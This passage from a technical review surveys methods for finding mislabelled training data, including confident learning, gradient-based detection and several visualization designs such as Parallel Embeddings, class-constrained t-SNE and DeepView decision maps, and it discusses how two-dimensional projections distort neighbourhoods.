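A network may be more confident about some classes than others, so the method gives each class its own threshold, the average probability of the class among the items labelled with it:

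$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i \,:\, \text{label of } i \text{ is } j} p_j(x_i),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of items labelled $j$. An item counts as a probable member of class $j$ if its probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$. If several classes pass, the one with the highest probability wins. Items whose winning class differs from their label become candidates, and items for which no class passes are left alone.

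Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for dogs and 0.6 for cats. A photograph labelled "cat" gets 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. Its single-item score is 0.70, but confident learning doesn't flag it, because 0.7 is below the dog threshold. Another photograph, labelled "dog", gets 0.65 for cat and 0.35 for dog. Its single-item score is lower, at 0.65, but confident learning flags it because 0.65 is above the cat threshold. Northcutt and colleagues then sort the candidates by the probability of the label minus the highest probability of any other class. For misclassified items, this gives the same order as the single-item score, so the two methods differ mainly in which items they include.

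Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method flags all the wrong labels and no correct ones if the predicted probabilities are close enough to ideal ones and most labels in each class are correct. They also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. This is false if, for example, labellers miss bicycles only when a car is in front of them. When 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomly changed to other classes, the standard version found 84–91% of the wrong labels, and 67–78% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

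Counting candidates by pairs of classes can also reveal problems with the classes themselves. In ImageNet's training images, the largest count was 645 images labeled "projectile" that probably showed missiles. A missile is a projectile, so neither label is wrong. ImageNet also listed the class "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, twice. Correcting such labels one by one would be pointless until someone merges or redefines the classes.

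### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Five paid online workers checked each flagged label, except in the largest datasets, where they checked a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

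| Collection | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average across the ten collections, the workers confirmed 51% of the candidates, and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. Many false alarms were unusual examples with correct labels, such as a picture taken from inside a cockpit and labelled as an aeroplane.

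To find out how many errors the method missed, which the table can't show, experts examined 1,934 ImageNet images, including some that the method had not flagged. They found label problems in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the others. The method had flagged only about 11% of the images, so these rates imply that it caught roughly a quarter of all the problems. In more than half of the problems it missed, both the given label and another label were right. The method flagged about 40% of the images for which the experts preferred a label proposed by the network to the given one.

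More accurate networks don't necessarily make better lists. The large network NASNet predicted the original, wrong label for 19.6% of the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the workers agreed on a correction, while the small network ResNet-18 did so for 6.5%. None of these images were in the training set, so NASNet must have learned patterns in the labelling errors. The comparison somewhat favours ResNet-18, because a similar network, ResNet-50, had proposed the corrections.

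### Detection methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons have not produced a clear winner. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested many combinations of scores and training procedures on images and tables of data. The most reliable one averages an item's probabilities over all epochs, or passes through the training data, and then computes

$$\log \frac{\max_{k \neq \text{label}} \bar p_k}{\bar p_{\text{label}}} ,$$

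where $\bar p$ is the average. Suppose a network gives a dog with the label "cat" probabilities of 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for cat in its first seven epochs. It then memorises the label and gives 0.02 and 0.97 in the last three. The final prediction matches the label, but the averages are 0.566 for dog and 0.361 for cat, so the score is still positive. Apart from confident learning, most methods worked better with such records of ordinary training than with cross-validation.

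If no such records exist, a fully trained network's predictions can be almost useless. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, used a set of human labels for CIFAR-10 in which 39.4% of the labels they examined were wrong. They compared three ways of flagging labels, after two epochs of training and after 40:

| An item is flagged if | After 2 epochs | After 40 epochs |
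|---|---|---|
| its prediction differs from its label | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| most of its ten nearest neighbours in features have another label | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| another label fits its gradient better | 38.8% | 28.9% |

An item's gradient describes how training on that item would change the network's weights. When the network memorises a label, the gradient gets smaller but largely keeps its pattern across the weights. Li and colleagues compare that pattern with the average for each class, replace the item's label with the closest other class, and flag the item if the new label fits better. After 40 epochs, the method found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the items it flagged were mislabelled.

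Confident learning did well in the same study but needed four extra training runs. Over 11 data sets with wrong labels, 85% of its flags were correct on average. It flagged nearly as many items as there were wrong labels, which implies that it found roughly four in five of them. When every wrong label named a class similar to the correct one, only 77% of its flags were correct on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100. In those tests, at least 95% of the gradient method's flags were correct. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, however, the gradient method found only 28% of confusions between related classes, compared with 54% of other confusions.

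Other researchers report worse results for confident learning. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) says it misses many wrong labels, particularly when those labels have damaged the classifier. For tabular data, *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a benchmark in which no detector was consistently best and wrong labels often lay near the boundaries between classes. Sorting items by score works badly near these boundaries, because a borderline prediction gives a low score even if the label is wrong.

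Systematic errors are harder still to detect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven student volunteers took about two years to check all 400,000 labels in a popular collection of scanned documents. Around 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including 31% of the "letter" labels. When the checkers could replace a wrong "letter" label with a better one, the new label was "memo" 84% of the time. The collection never had written definitions of its classes, so the same mistakes occur in the training and test data. Larson and Leach argue that a network learns these mistakes as if they were rules and becomes confident in the wrong labels, so confident learning fails to detect them.

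For example, the test set contains 54 copies of a placeholder page stating that the image is not available. They belong to none of the 16 classes, but 43 are labeled "advertisement", and all 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54. A work list would contain only the other 11 pages, with "advertisement" as the proposed label, which is also wrong.

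### What a plot adds to a sorted list

A feature plot could help with the placeholder pages. They look almost identical, so their features should be almost identical too. A reviewer who opened one of the 11 flagged pages could then lasso the whole cluster. More generally, a plot shows the items around a candidate, including those whose predictions match their labels. It also shows whether many candidates have something in common, which might point to a misunderstood class or a code error. The reviewer can then correct the group at once.

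A list is usually better for deciding what to check first. Its order comes from comparing the full probability vectors, without the distortions of a projection, and is always the same for the same predictions. A reviewer can also work down the list in batches of 100 and stop when few labels in a batch turn out to be wrong.

Li and colleagues' results support using predictions for the ranking, even after memorisation. They measured how often a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen right one, where chance is 50%. Over 22 combinations of labels and networks, ranking by the network's loss on each item averaged 84%, while ranking by the labels of the item's ten nearest neighbours in feature space averaged 73%. The neighbours came from the full feature space, so a two-dimensional plot would probably not have done better. However, a simple yes/no test based on neighbours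 had still flagged more items than one based on predictions after 40 epochs. Reviewers may therefore do best to start from the ranked list and use the plot to examine what surrounds each candidate.

### When reviewers see the network's answer

Both kinds of tool usually show reviewers what the network predicted, and reviewers may adopt that answer without looking carefully. This does more harm when fewer of the candidates are really wrong. Of the 275 candidates in CIFAR-10, the workers judged 54 labels wrong and 221 right. A reviewer who corrected all 54 but also accepted the network's answer for a quarter of the other 221 would introduce 55 new errors and leave the data slightly worse than before. For MNIST, with 15 wrong labels and 85 right ones, accepting the network's answer for 18% of the right ones would be enough to cancel the gain. Bäuerle and colleagues' study was a poor test of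 this danger because most of the items on the list were planted errors and digits are easy to read.

Northcutt and colleagues showed their workers the given label and the predicted one in random order, with example images of both classes, and let them also answer "both" or "neither". Even with these precautions, the workers settled on the predicted label for 24.7% of the flagged ImageNet images that experts also reviewed, while the experts did so for 17.7%. The experts chose "neither" more often (10.6% against 6.4%). For example, one image labeled "tick" showed a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a scorpion, but the workers chose the network's label, "scorpion".

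The difference doesn't prove that seeing the prediction swayed the workers. The experts also saw both labels, but they spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' five, and could look up unfamiliar classes. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts may have known a better answer than the two shown. A direct test would show the prediction to a random half of the reviewers and hide it from the rest.

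A mistake that a reviewer adopts is also hard to undo in a system like Bäuerle and colleagues', because items the reviewer has changed or confirmed don't return to the list. Asking reviewers for their own label before showing them the other two would reduce the risk. Mixing in some unflagged items would also help, because reviewers could no longer assume that every label they see is suspect. The errors found among those items would give an estimate of how many the list misses.

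Many visual tools for labelling avoid the problem by not showing predictions at all. In July 2026, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, published a survey of ten years of papers from IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference. It includes 36 systems in which people assign or correct labels:

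| Labels on display | Systems |
|---|---|
| neither true nor predicted | 22 |
| both | 7 |
| predicted only | 5 |
| true only | 2 |

A system that collects labels for the first time can reasonably show neither true labels nor predictions, because the true labels don't exist yet and predictions could influence the labeller. But someone correcting existing labels needs to compare them with the predictions, and only seven of the 36 systems display both.

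## Alternatives to three separate plots

Visualization researchers distinguish three basic layouts for comparing charts. Juxtaposition places the charts side by side. Superposition draws one on top of the other in the same coordinates. Explicit encoding draws the relationship between them, such as the difference between two values. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (L'Yi, Jo and Seo, 2020) reviewed 127 papers and found 245 examples. Juxtaposition accounted for 106, superposition for 39, explicit encoding for 38 and combinations for 55. Only 15 of the examples were scatter plots.

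Viewers of juxtaposed charts have to remember one while they look at the other, and they easily miss small differences. Superposition brings the marks closer together, but they can cover one another. With explicit encoding, viewers don't have to search for the relationship, but they see only the one the designer chose, which can be hard to interpret without the original data.

Linked scatter plots combine juxtaposition with explicit marks by placing the plots side by side and highlighting the same items in each. L'Yi and colleagues cite user studies in which adding explicit marks to juxtaposed charts improved performance. Those studies used bar charts and network diagrams, so the benefit may differ for scatter plots.

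The opacity of the dots in the x-ray system is also explicit encoding, because it shows the difference between an item's label and its prediction. Features and predictions have no matching entries to subtract, so a designer first has to define what counts as a conflict between them. For example, an item could count as a conflict if most of its nearest neighbours in feature space have a different predicted class from its own.

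Another option is animation, which shows the charts one after another in the same place and moves the marks between them. L'Yi and colleagues report mixed results. In one study, people found the largest change between two bar charts more easily with animation than with juxtaposition, but in another, animated network diagrams confused participants. Experts who watched dots move between several t-SNE plots found it mentally demanding to track them.

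### Making the layouts line up

Superposition and animation work only if an item's position means the same thing in both plots, and in separately computed t-SNE layouts it doesn't. The t-SNE objective function depends only on the distances between dots, so rotating, mirroring or shifting a whole plot doesn't change its value. A program can correct for this by turning one plot until it matches the other as closely as possible. But the random starting positions also affect where clusters lie relative to one another. If two of ten clusters have swapped places, no rotation will put them back without misplacing the other eight.

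A simple remedy is to use the final positions from the first plot as the starting positions for the second. Clusters then tend to stay where they were unless the new data push them apart. However, the program may settle on a worse layout than it would from a random start.

Dynamic t-SNE, a method for data that change over time, goes further and penalises movement. For two plots of the same items, the idea amounts to minimising

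$$C^{(1)} + C^{(2)} + \beta \sum_i \lVert y_i^{(1)} - y_i^{(2)}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $C^{(1)}$ and $C^{(2)}$ are the t-SNE costs of the two plots and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0$ the plots are independent. With a very large $\beta$ they are nearly identical, even if the data behind them are not. Aligned plots can therefore make two descriptions look more similar than they are.

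A joint projection places labels and predictions on one plane, which PCA can do by using the same two directions for both. Each item then has a label dot and a prediction dot, and the line between them represents its error. PCA can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so a long line always means a large error, but a large error may also appear as a short line if it lies mostly in directions that the plot leaves out. This plot can't include feature vectors because their entries don't correspond to attributes.

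### Parallel Embeddings

Designers can also leave the layouts unaligned and draw lines between them. Arendt, Nur and colleagues (2020), in *Parallel Embeddings*, first tried connecting every item's dot in one plot to its dot in the next, but so many lines crossed that the picture was unreadable. They therefore grouped the items in four steps:

1. Project each set of vectors with UMAP.
2. Group the dots in each plot by repeatedly merging the closest groups. The user chooses how many clusters to keep.
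3. Combine the items that belong to the same sequence of clusters into a cohort.
4. Draw one curve per cohort from plot to plot, routed around clusters to which the cohort doesn't belong.

Arendt and colleagues used this method to compare layers of a network and stages of its training, but it would also suit labels, features and predictions. In a collection of pet photographs, most items would be in the cohort "cat, cat, cat" or "dog, dog, dog". A thin curve from the cat cluster in the label plot to the dog clusters in the other two would contain photographs that may be mislabeled. However, the number of cohorts can grow quickly. Ten clusters in each of three plots allow up to 1,000 cohorts.

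In a user study of Parallel Embeddings, 24 students with knowledge of deep learning compared two versions of a network's activations for images of ten dog breeds. Half compared an early and a late stage of training, with accuracies of 76.9% and 80.3%, and the other half compared two layers. Each student used both Parallel Embeddings and two windows of the Embedding Projector on separate monitors. They had to name the breeds that the network most often got right or wrong, and those whose classification had improved or worsened between the two versions.

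Precision and recall tended to be higher with Parallel Embeddings, but the difference was clear only for recall on the question about changes. Students who compared stages of training were also faster with it, while those who compared layers showed no clear difference in time. The two Embedding Projector windows were not linked, so students had to look up the same image in each by hand. The study is evidence that linking the plots helps, but it can't show whether lines work better than highlighting. Parallel Embeddings also displayed bar charts of the breeds and larger images, which may explain part of its advantage.

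### Class-constrained t-SNE

*Class-constrained t-SNE* (Meng, van den Elzen and colleagues, 2023) puts features and predictions in a single plot, with a dot for each item and a landmark for each class. Items with similar features should be close together, and each item should be close to the landmarks of the classes to which the classifier gives a high probability.

The cost for the features, $C_F$, is the ordinary t-SNE cost, which compares the neighbour probabilities $p_{ij}$ with the similarities $q_{ij}$ on the plane. The cost for the predictions compares the classifier's probabilities with distances to the landmarks. Let $t_{iu}$ be the probability that item $i$ belongs to class $u$, let $v_u$ be the position of that class's landmark, and let $m$ be the number of classes. The method turns the distances on the plane into probabilities with the same Student-t curve that t-SNE uses:

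$$r_{iu} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - v_u\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{s=1}^{m} (1 + \lVert y_i - v_s\rVert^2)^{-1}} .$$

Suppose there are two classes, and a dot lies at distance 1 from the "dog" landmark and $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ from the "cat" landmark. The two terms are $1/2$ and $1/8$, so $r$ is 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat. This position suits a photograph if the classifier also gives it probabilities of 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for cat.

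Many other positions would suit it equally well. If an item has a probability of 0.5 for each class, every point on the line midway between the two landmarks gives a perfect match, including points far outside the plot. Meng and colleagues therefore add a distance penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$C_P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \sum_{u=1}^{m} t_{iu} \log \frac{t_{iu}}{r_{iu}} + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{u=1}^{m} t_{iu} \lVert y_i - v_u\rVert^2 \right].$$

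The penalty is smallest at the average of the landmarks, weighted by the item's probabilities. For the undecided item, this is halfway between the two landmarks.

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two costs. The program moves the dots to lower

$$(1-\alpha)\, C_F + \alpha\, C_P ,$$

but always moves the landmarks to lower $C_P$ alone. With $\alpha = 0$, the dots therefore form an ordinary t-SNE plot of the features, and the landmarks settle among them where they best match the predictions. With $\alpha = 1$, only the predictions determine the layout.

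The algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute $p_{ij}$ from the features and the chosen perplexity, and get $t_{iu}$ from the classifier.
2. Place the dots and landmarks at random near the centre.
3. Compute $q_{ij}$ and $r_{iu}$ from the current positions.
4. Move every dot and landmark a small step in the direction that lowers its cost, plus a fraction of its previous step. The step size for landmarks is multiplied by $m/n$.
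5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds.

The effect of the landmarks on a dot follows from the gradient of $C_P$, which points in the direction of the steepest increase:

$$\frac{\partial C_P}{\partial y_i} = \frac{2}{n} \sum_{u=1}^{m} \left[ \frac{t_{iu} - r_{iu}}{1 + \lVert y_i - v_u\rVert^2} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\, t_{iu} \right] (y_i - v_u) .$$

The dot moves in the opposite direction. The first term in the brackets pulls it toward a landmark if the classifier's probability is higher than the one on the plane, and pushes it away if the probability is lower. The second term, which comes from the penalty, only pulls the dot toward landmarks.

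Older designs place the classes at fixed points on a circle, which can make different predictions look alike. With four classes at the corners of a square, an item whose predicted probability is split evenly between two opposite corners lands in the middle, and so does one split evenly among all four. Making the points movable reduces this problem because classes that the classifier often confuses can move close together.

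To let users change $\alpha$ smoothly, the program starts each layout from the previous one. It also skips early exaggeration, a phase in which t-SNE temporarily strengthens the attraction between neighbours. Users can then watch items move as the plot changes from features to predictions.

### Tests of the combined plot

Meng and colleagues first used artificial data with ten features and five clusters in four classes. Classes 0 and 1 each had one cluster of 100 items, and these two clusters were very close together. Class 2 had a separate cluster of 100, and class 3 had two clusters of 50. The researchers also added a few items with features typical of class 3 but the label 0. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 70% of the data, and it classified 84% of the rest correctly.

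With $\alpha = 0$, the plot largely reproduced the clusters in the data. With $\alpha = 1$, each class gathered around its landmark, and many dots lay between the landmarks of classes 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, items from the class 3 clusters that the classifier assigned to class 0 moved away from those clusters. If these were the deliberately mislabelled items, the classifier had reproduced their wrong labels, so comparing predictions with labels would not have revealed them.

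The penalty weight $\lambda$ mattered only at the extremes. Below 0.1, some dots ended up far from the others, and above 8, all the dots collapsed towards a line. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5, but note that the limits can differ for other data.

They then used 4,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. A convolutional network trained on 2,800 of them reached 85% accuracy on the other 1,200. To make its probabilities less overconfident, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction with different neurons randomly switched off. At $\alpha = 0.5$, shirts, coats, T-shirts, dresses and pullovers separated more clearly than in the plot of the features alone.

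Several dots that the network classified as trousers lay outside the main trouser cluster. They were scattered when $\alpha = 0$, so they didn't look like typical trousers, but the network gave them a high probability of being trousers. The researchers opened the images and found that the network was right. Another dot had features that suggested trousers, but the network classified it as a dress, and the image turned out to show trousers. A conflict between features and prediction can therefore lead a user to either an unusual image that the network classifies correctly or a misclassified one.

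The "features" in this test were the images' pixels, not the network's hidden features. Two pairs of trousers can differ in many pixels and still produce similar activations in the last hidden layer. The scattered trousers therefore show where the pixels and the prediction conflict, and they might have been among the other trousers in a plot of the hidden features. The plot also included the training images. It coloured images by predicted class and didn't show the true labels, so users had to open images to check whether a prediction was wrong.

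For comparison, Meng and colleagues built a baseline without landmarks that adds two ordinary t-SNE loss functions, one for distances between features and one for distances between class probabilities. In the artificial data, some outliers that stood out in the new method's plot were indistinguishable in the baseline's. The researchers also measured trustworthiness and continuity, two scores for how well a plot preserves neighbourhoods, and found that their method generally preserved the features better when it combined the two structures. As $\alpha$ increased, the classes became easier to separate visually.

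At intermediate values of $\alpha$, a dot between two clusters may represent an item about which the classifier is undecided, or one whose features and prediction conflict. Moving $\alpha$ to each end of its range helps to distinguish the two cases. The choice of $\alpha$ can also change the apparent groups. In a plot of 3,430 visualization papers sorted into eight topics, the "graph" papers formed two groups at $\alpha = 0.5$, one on graphs and trees and the other on data with many variables, but these groups merged at $\alpha = 0.75$.

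### Do side-by-side plots hide conflicts?

Meng and colleagues argue that conflicts like those among the trousers are hard to find in side-by-side plots, such as the Embedding Comparator's. The items are scattered in the feature plot and hidden among confident predictions in the prediction plot. However, Huang and colleagues report that scientists who used the x-ray system praised the linking between its views.

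Both can be right, because linking helps only once the user has selected the right dots. If a user lassoes the roughly 400 dots around the trouser landmark, most of the highlighted dots in the feature plot will probably form one cluster, and the few outside it will be easy to see. Shirts overlap with coats and pullovers, so an unusual shirt would be much harder to spot. The combined plot moves such items away from the cluster before the user selects anything.

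A program could also mark conflicts in ordinary linked plots without moving any dots. It could find each item's ten nearest neighbours in feature space, count how many have a different predicted class, and colour each dot by that count. Meng and colleagues didn't compare their method with this option or with linked plots. They also had no users search for conflicts, so their examples show that a combined plot can make conflicts visible, but not that it helps people find more of them.

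The method also doesn't work directly for the x-ray images. It requires each item's probabilities to add up to 1, but the x-ray network gives 17 independent scores. Treating each attribute as two classes, "present" and "absent", would satisfy the requirement, though the user would then need 17 plots.

### Colouring the plane by prediction

Another way to combine the views is to place each dot by its features, colour it by its label, and colour the background by the network's predictions. One plot then shows the features, labels and predictions together. A dot in the "cat" colour on a background in the "dog" colour would be an item labelled "cat" in a region that the network classifies as "dog".

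In an ordinary scatter plot, viewers have to guess where the decision boundary runs between the dots. Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea (2019), in *Image-Based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries*, filled the gaps by colouring every pixel. For each pixel, their program chooses several points, estimates a high-dimensional vector for each, and runs the classifier on these vectors. The most common class sets the pixel's hue, and the share of points with that class sets how strong the colour is, so pixels near a boundary look grey. Brightness shows how many samples the pixel contains.

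The method was tested on handwritten zeros and ones with a classifier that was 99.8% accurate. Changing the resolution from 50 by 50 to 500 by 500 pixels, or the minimum number of samples per pixel from 1 to 15, made little difference to the overall picture. This shows that the drawing is stable, but not that the estimated vectors represent the data well.

Estimating a vector from a point on the plane is called inverse projection. No exact inverse exists, because many different vectors can land on the same point. For PCA, the simplest estimate is

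$$x = \bar{x} + y_1 u_1 + y_2 u_2 ,$$

which assumes that the item is average in every direction the plot leaves out. Suppose the data have three features, each with an average of zero, and the plot shows only the first two. The classifier predicts "ring" when the third feature exceeds 1. An item with features $(1, 1, 2)$ gets the prediction "ring", but the inverse projection gives $(1, 1, 0)$, so the background under its dot shows "no ring". The item's own prediction and the colour under it disagree although the classifier has made only one decision about the item.

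Methods with curved inverses have the same basic limit. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that the estimated vectors always form a two-dimensional surface in the data space, so the map shows the classifier's real boundaries only where they cross this surface. Even for data with three dimensions, the maps gave no information about the classifier's behaviour away from the surface. A follow-up, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that smoother surfaces fit the data points less closely.

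*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets users move the surface. A neural network learns 16 extra numbers per item that describe what the projection has lost, and a second network reconstructs the item from these numbers and its position on the plane. Where the plane has no items, the program interpolates the extra numbers from nearby ones. Users can then pull part of the surface towards an item they choose. The main demonstration is editing pictures of animal faces, for example making a frowning dog smile. In a decision map, the same control could show whether a background colour changes when the surface moves.

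### DeepView and DeepVisualInsight

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, changed the projection itself so that it focuses on differences that affect the classifier. Their method divides the straight line between two images into small steps and adds up the changes along it:

$$d(x, x') \approx \sum_k \Big[ (1-\gamma)\, D\big(f(s_{k-1}), f(s_k)\big) + \gamma\, \lVert s_{k-1} - s_k\rVert \Big].$$

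Here $s_k$ are the points along the line, $f$ gives the class probabilities, and $D$ measures how much those probabilities differ. The weight $\gamma$, set to 0.65, determines how much ordinary distance counts. Because the sum covers the whole line, two images classified as cats can be far apart if the images between them are classified as dogs.

DeepView then projects the items with a version of UMAP, lays a grid over the plane, estimates an image for each grid point, and colours the point by the network's prediction and certainty. Each estimate is a weighted average of reference vectors, with more weight on those nearby. Each item is a dot in the colour of its label, and a cross in another colour marks a prediction that differs from the label. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) builds on the same four steps for language models.

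Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 photographs with a network that was 91.7% accurate. A classifier that used each dot's five nearest neighbours reproduced the network's predictions for 96.3% of the images, compared with 18.3% when UMAP used only Euclidean distance between pixels. The first figure is high partly because DeepView uses the predictions to compute the distances, so the tidy clusters are not evidence that the image data separate the classes.

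They also checked whether the background matched the network's prediction for the original image. It did for 99.5% of the images used to build the inverse but only 83.3% of the others, so about one in six of these lay on the wrong colour. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%. The mark for an item's own prediction is therefore more reliable than the colour under its dot. The match can't be checked in empty parts of the map, which have no original images.

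The map can still help users find real problems. In another test, Schulz and colleagues trained a network on clothing images after adding a small pattern to some of the images and changing the labels of those images. The network was still 90% accurate on normal test images. On the map, some supposed trousers lay unexpectedly close to bags, and the estimated images there showed bags with a pattern in the top right corner. The network had learned to classify bags with this pattern as trousers.

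*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to hidden features and to successive stages of training. It trains an autoencoder for each stage to project the features onto the plane and back. To place the boundaries more accurately, it blends pairs of images from different classes until the network's two highest outputs are almost equal, then adds these blends to the autoencoder's training data. Each autoencoder starts with the weights of the previous one, and large changes to them are penalised, which keeps the maps aligned over time.

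In one case study, the researchers changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 images before training. The mislabelled images stayed in the regions of their original classes through the early and middle stages, then moved to the regions of their wrong labels late in training. A user who saw only the final map could miss them, as with other memorised labels. The researchers knew which labels were wrong and coloured those dots black, so they didn't test whether someone could find the mislabelled images without that help.

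*UnProjection* (2021) describes another map, which is pale where several classifiers disagree. Users can point to a pale area and see an estimated image for that spot, such as a shape between a one and a seven.

Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) compared three decision map techniques, including DeepView, in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, and none consistently outperformed the others. *ShapDBM* (2026) explores maps based on Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributes to a prediction. For multi-label data, one background colour can't show 17 separate decisions, so users would need a map for each attribute.

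### Changes across layers and training

Comparing many layers or saved copies of a network would require dozens of scatter plots. *LatentFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises such comparisons for networks that predict properties of molecules. Its main view is a matrix with, for example, layers as rows and stages of training as columns. Each cell shows the clusters of molecules in that layer at that stage. The width of the bands between neighbouring cells shows how many molecules move from one cluster to another, as in a Sankey diagram.

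Colours in the gaps between cells show what share of the molecules change cluster, so users can look for large changes first. Selecting a cell opens a scatter plot of its features, and pointing to a molecule traces its path through the clusters. For PCA, the scatter plots of all the versions being compared use the same two directions. For t-SNE and UMAP, the system uses variants that keep the layouts consistent.

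In the first case study, a chemist examined a network that predicts how well molecules dissolve in water. Early in training, the clusters largely separated molecules with aromatic rings, such as benzene, from molecules made of chains. By the last stage, the two types were mixed and the dots formed a gradient from low to high solubility, so the features had become more closely related to the property the network was supposed to predict. The less soluble cluster contained larger molecules, often with chlorine or related elements.

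The second case study compared two networks of the same design, one trained on a single three-dimensional shape of each molecule and the other on several. The early layers of both networks grouped the molecules similarly. In a later layer, however, the network trained on single shapes put nearly all molecules with a particular phosphorus group in one cluster, while the other network spread them over several clusters. The second network's layout also followed the values to be predicted more closely.

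Both case studies involved the same chemist, who had met with the developers twice a week for five months to design the system. The studies show that someone who knows the system well can use it to form detailed explanations, but not how a new user would manage or whether the chemist would have reached the same conclusions with ordinary scatter plots.

The flows also depend on the clustering method, so changing the method can make molecules appear to move. Liu and colleagues found the matrix easy to read with up to about ten clusters per cell, but cluttered with several dozen. They acknowledge that the summaries can hide molecules that behave differently from the rest of their group. These molecules may be the most important ones for someone looking for wrong labels.

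### Millions of items

Tools such as *WizMap*, which Liu and colleagues cite, and *Embedding Atlas* can draw millions of points, but most dots in a dense cluster will be invisible. With a million items, a view of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has only one pixel per item. Users therefore need zooming, filtering or summaries of dense regions before they can compare individual items.

The combined methods also take longer to compute. Class-constrained t-SNE compares every pair of items, which means about 8 million comparisons for the 4,000 clothing images. The ten landmarks add only 40,000 more. Meng and colleagues leave a faster version to future work. DeepView took about 90 seconds to compute the distances for 600 images. Because that time grows with the square of the number of items, a million images would take nearly eight years on the same computer without an approximation. DeepVisualInsight scales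 better and needed about 13 minutes to train one map for the full CIFAR-10 collection.

Plotting only the items whose prediction contradicts their label, like those on Bäuerle and colleagues' lists, would give users less to look at. But it would omit the correctly classified neighbours that help users judge these items. A tool could instead draw the whole collection as a faint density map and add separate dots only for the conflicting items.

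## What a two-dimensional plot can distort

Every design described so far depends on a projection, which can create a conflict between views or hide a real one. How much this matters depends on what the user reads from the plot. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) compared methods by task and rated t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, the separation of classes or the density of clusters. Other researchers' results support most of these ratings, but not the one for outliers.

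| What a user reads from the plot | Do t-SNE and UMAP support it? | What to compute from the original vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who is near whom | roughly: the right region, often not the right individuals | lists of nearest neighbours |
| How far apart clusters are | no | distances between cluster averages |
| How tight clusters are | no | average distance within each cluster |
| Which items are outliers | partly: isolated dots deserve a look, but many outliers end up inside clusters | distance to the nearest neighbours |

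### Who is near whom

t-SNE and UMAP are designed mainly to keep neighbours together, but a plane doesn't always have room for this. Suppose an item has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. A faithful drawing would put the six dots less than some radius $r$ from the central dot and at least $r$ from one another. But with six dots around a centre, at least two are separated by an angle of 60 degrees or less, which puts them less than $r$ apart, so the plane has room for only five such neighbours.

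*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that, for nearly all possible ways to link $n$ items as neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours closer than other items grows with $\log n$, even in spaces with unusual notions of distance. In ordinary Euclidean space, it grows in proportion to $n$ if a single radius has to separate neighbours from the rest. By an older result cited in the paper, nearly all patterns of links among 1,000 items need at least 67 dimensions.

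Most of these patterns look nothing like a trained classifier's features. If the items of each class are all neighbours of one another and have no neighbours in other classes, even a line can preserve these relations, with each class at its own point. Features close to neural collapse would be nearly this simple. Items between classes are probably the difficult ones to plot, and they are also the ones that someone looking for conflicts most wants to see.

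Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, measured how well plots preserve neighbourhoods, using three collections of gene measurements from single cells. In t-SNE and UMAP plots, between 15% and 40% of a cell's ten nearest dots were among its ten nearest neighbours in the original data. Yet the nearest dots identified the cell's type correctly more than 90% of the time. For PCA, the figures were below 5% and below 62%. The cell types came from clustering, which might have favoured some methods, but a simulation with known types led to the same conclusion. A user who lassoes 50 dots can therefore expect mostly similar items, but the dot right beside a particular image may well not be one of its nearest neighbours in the original data.

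### How far apart and how tight

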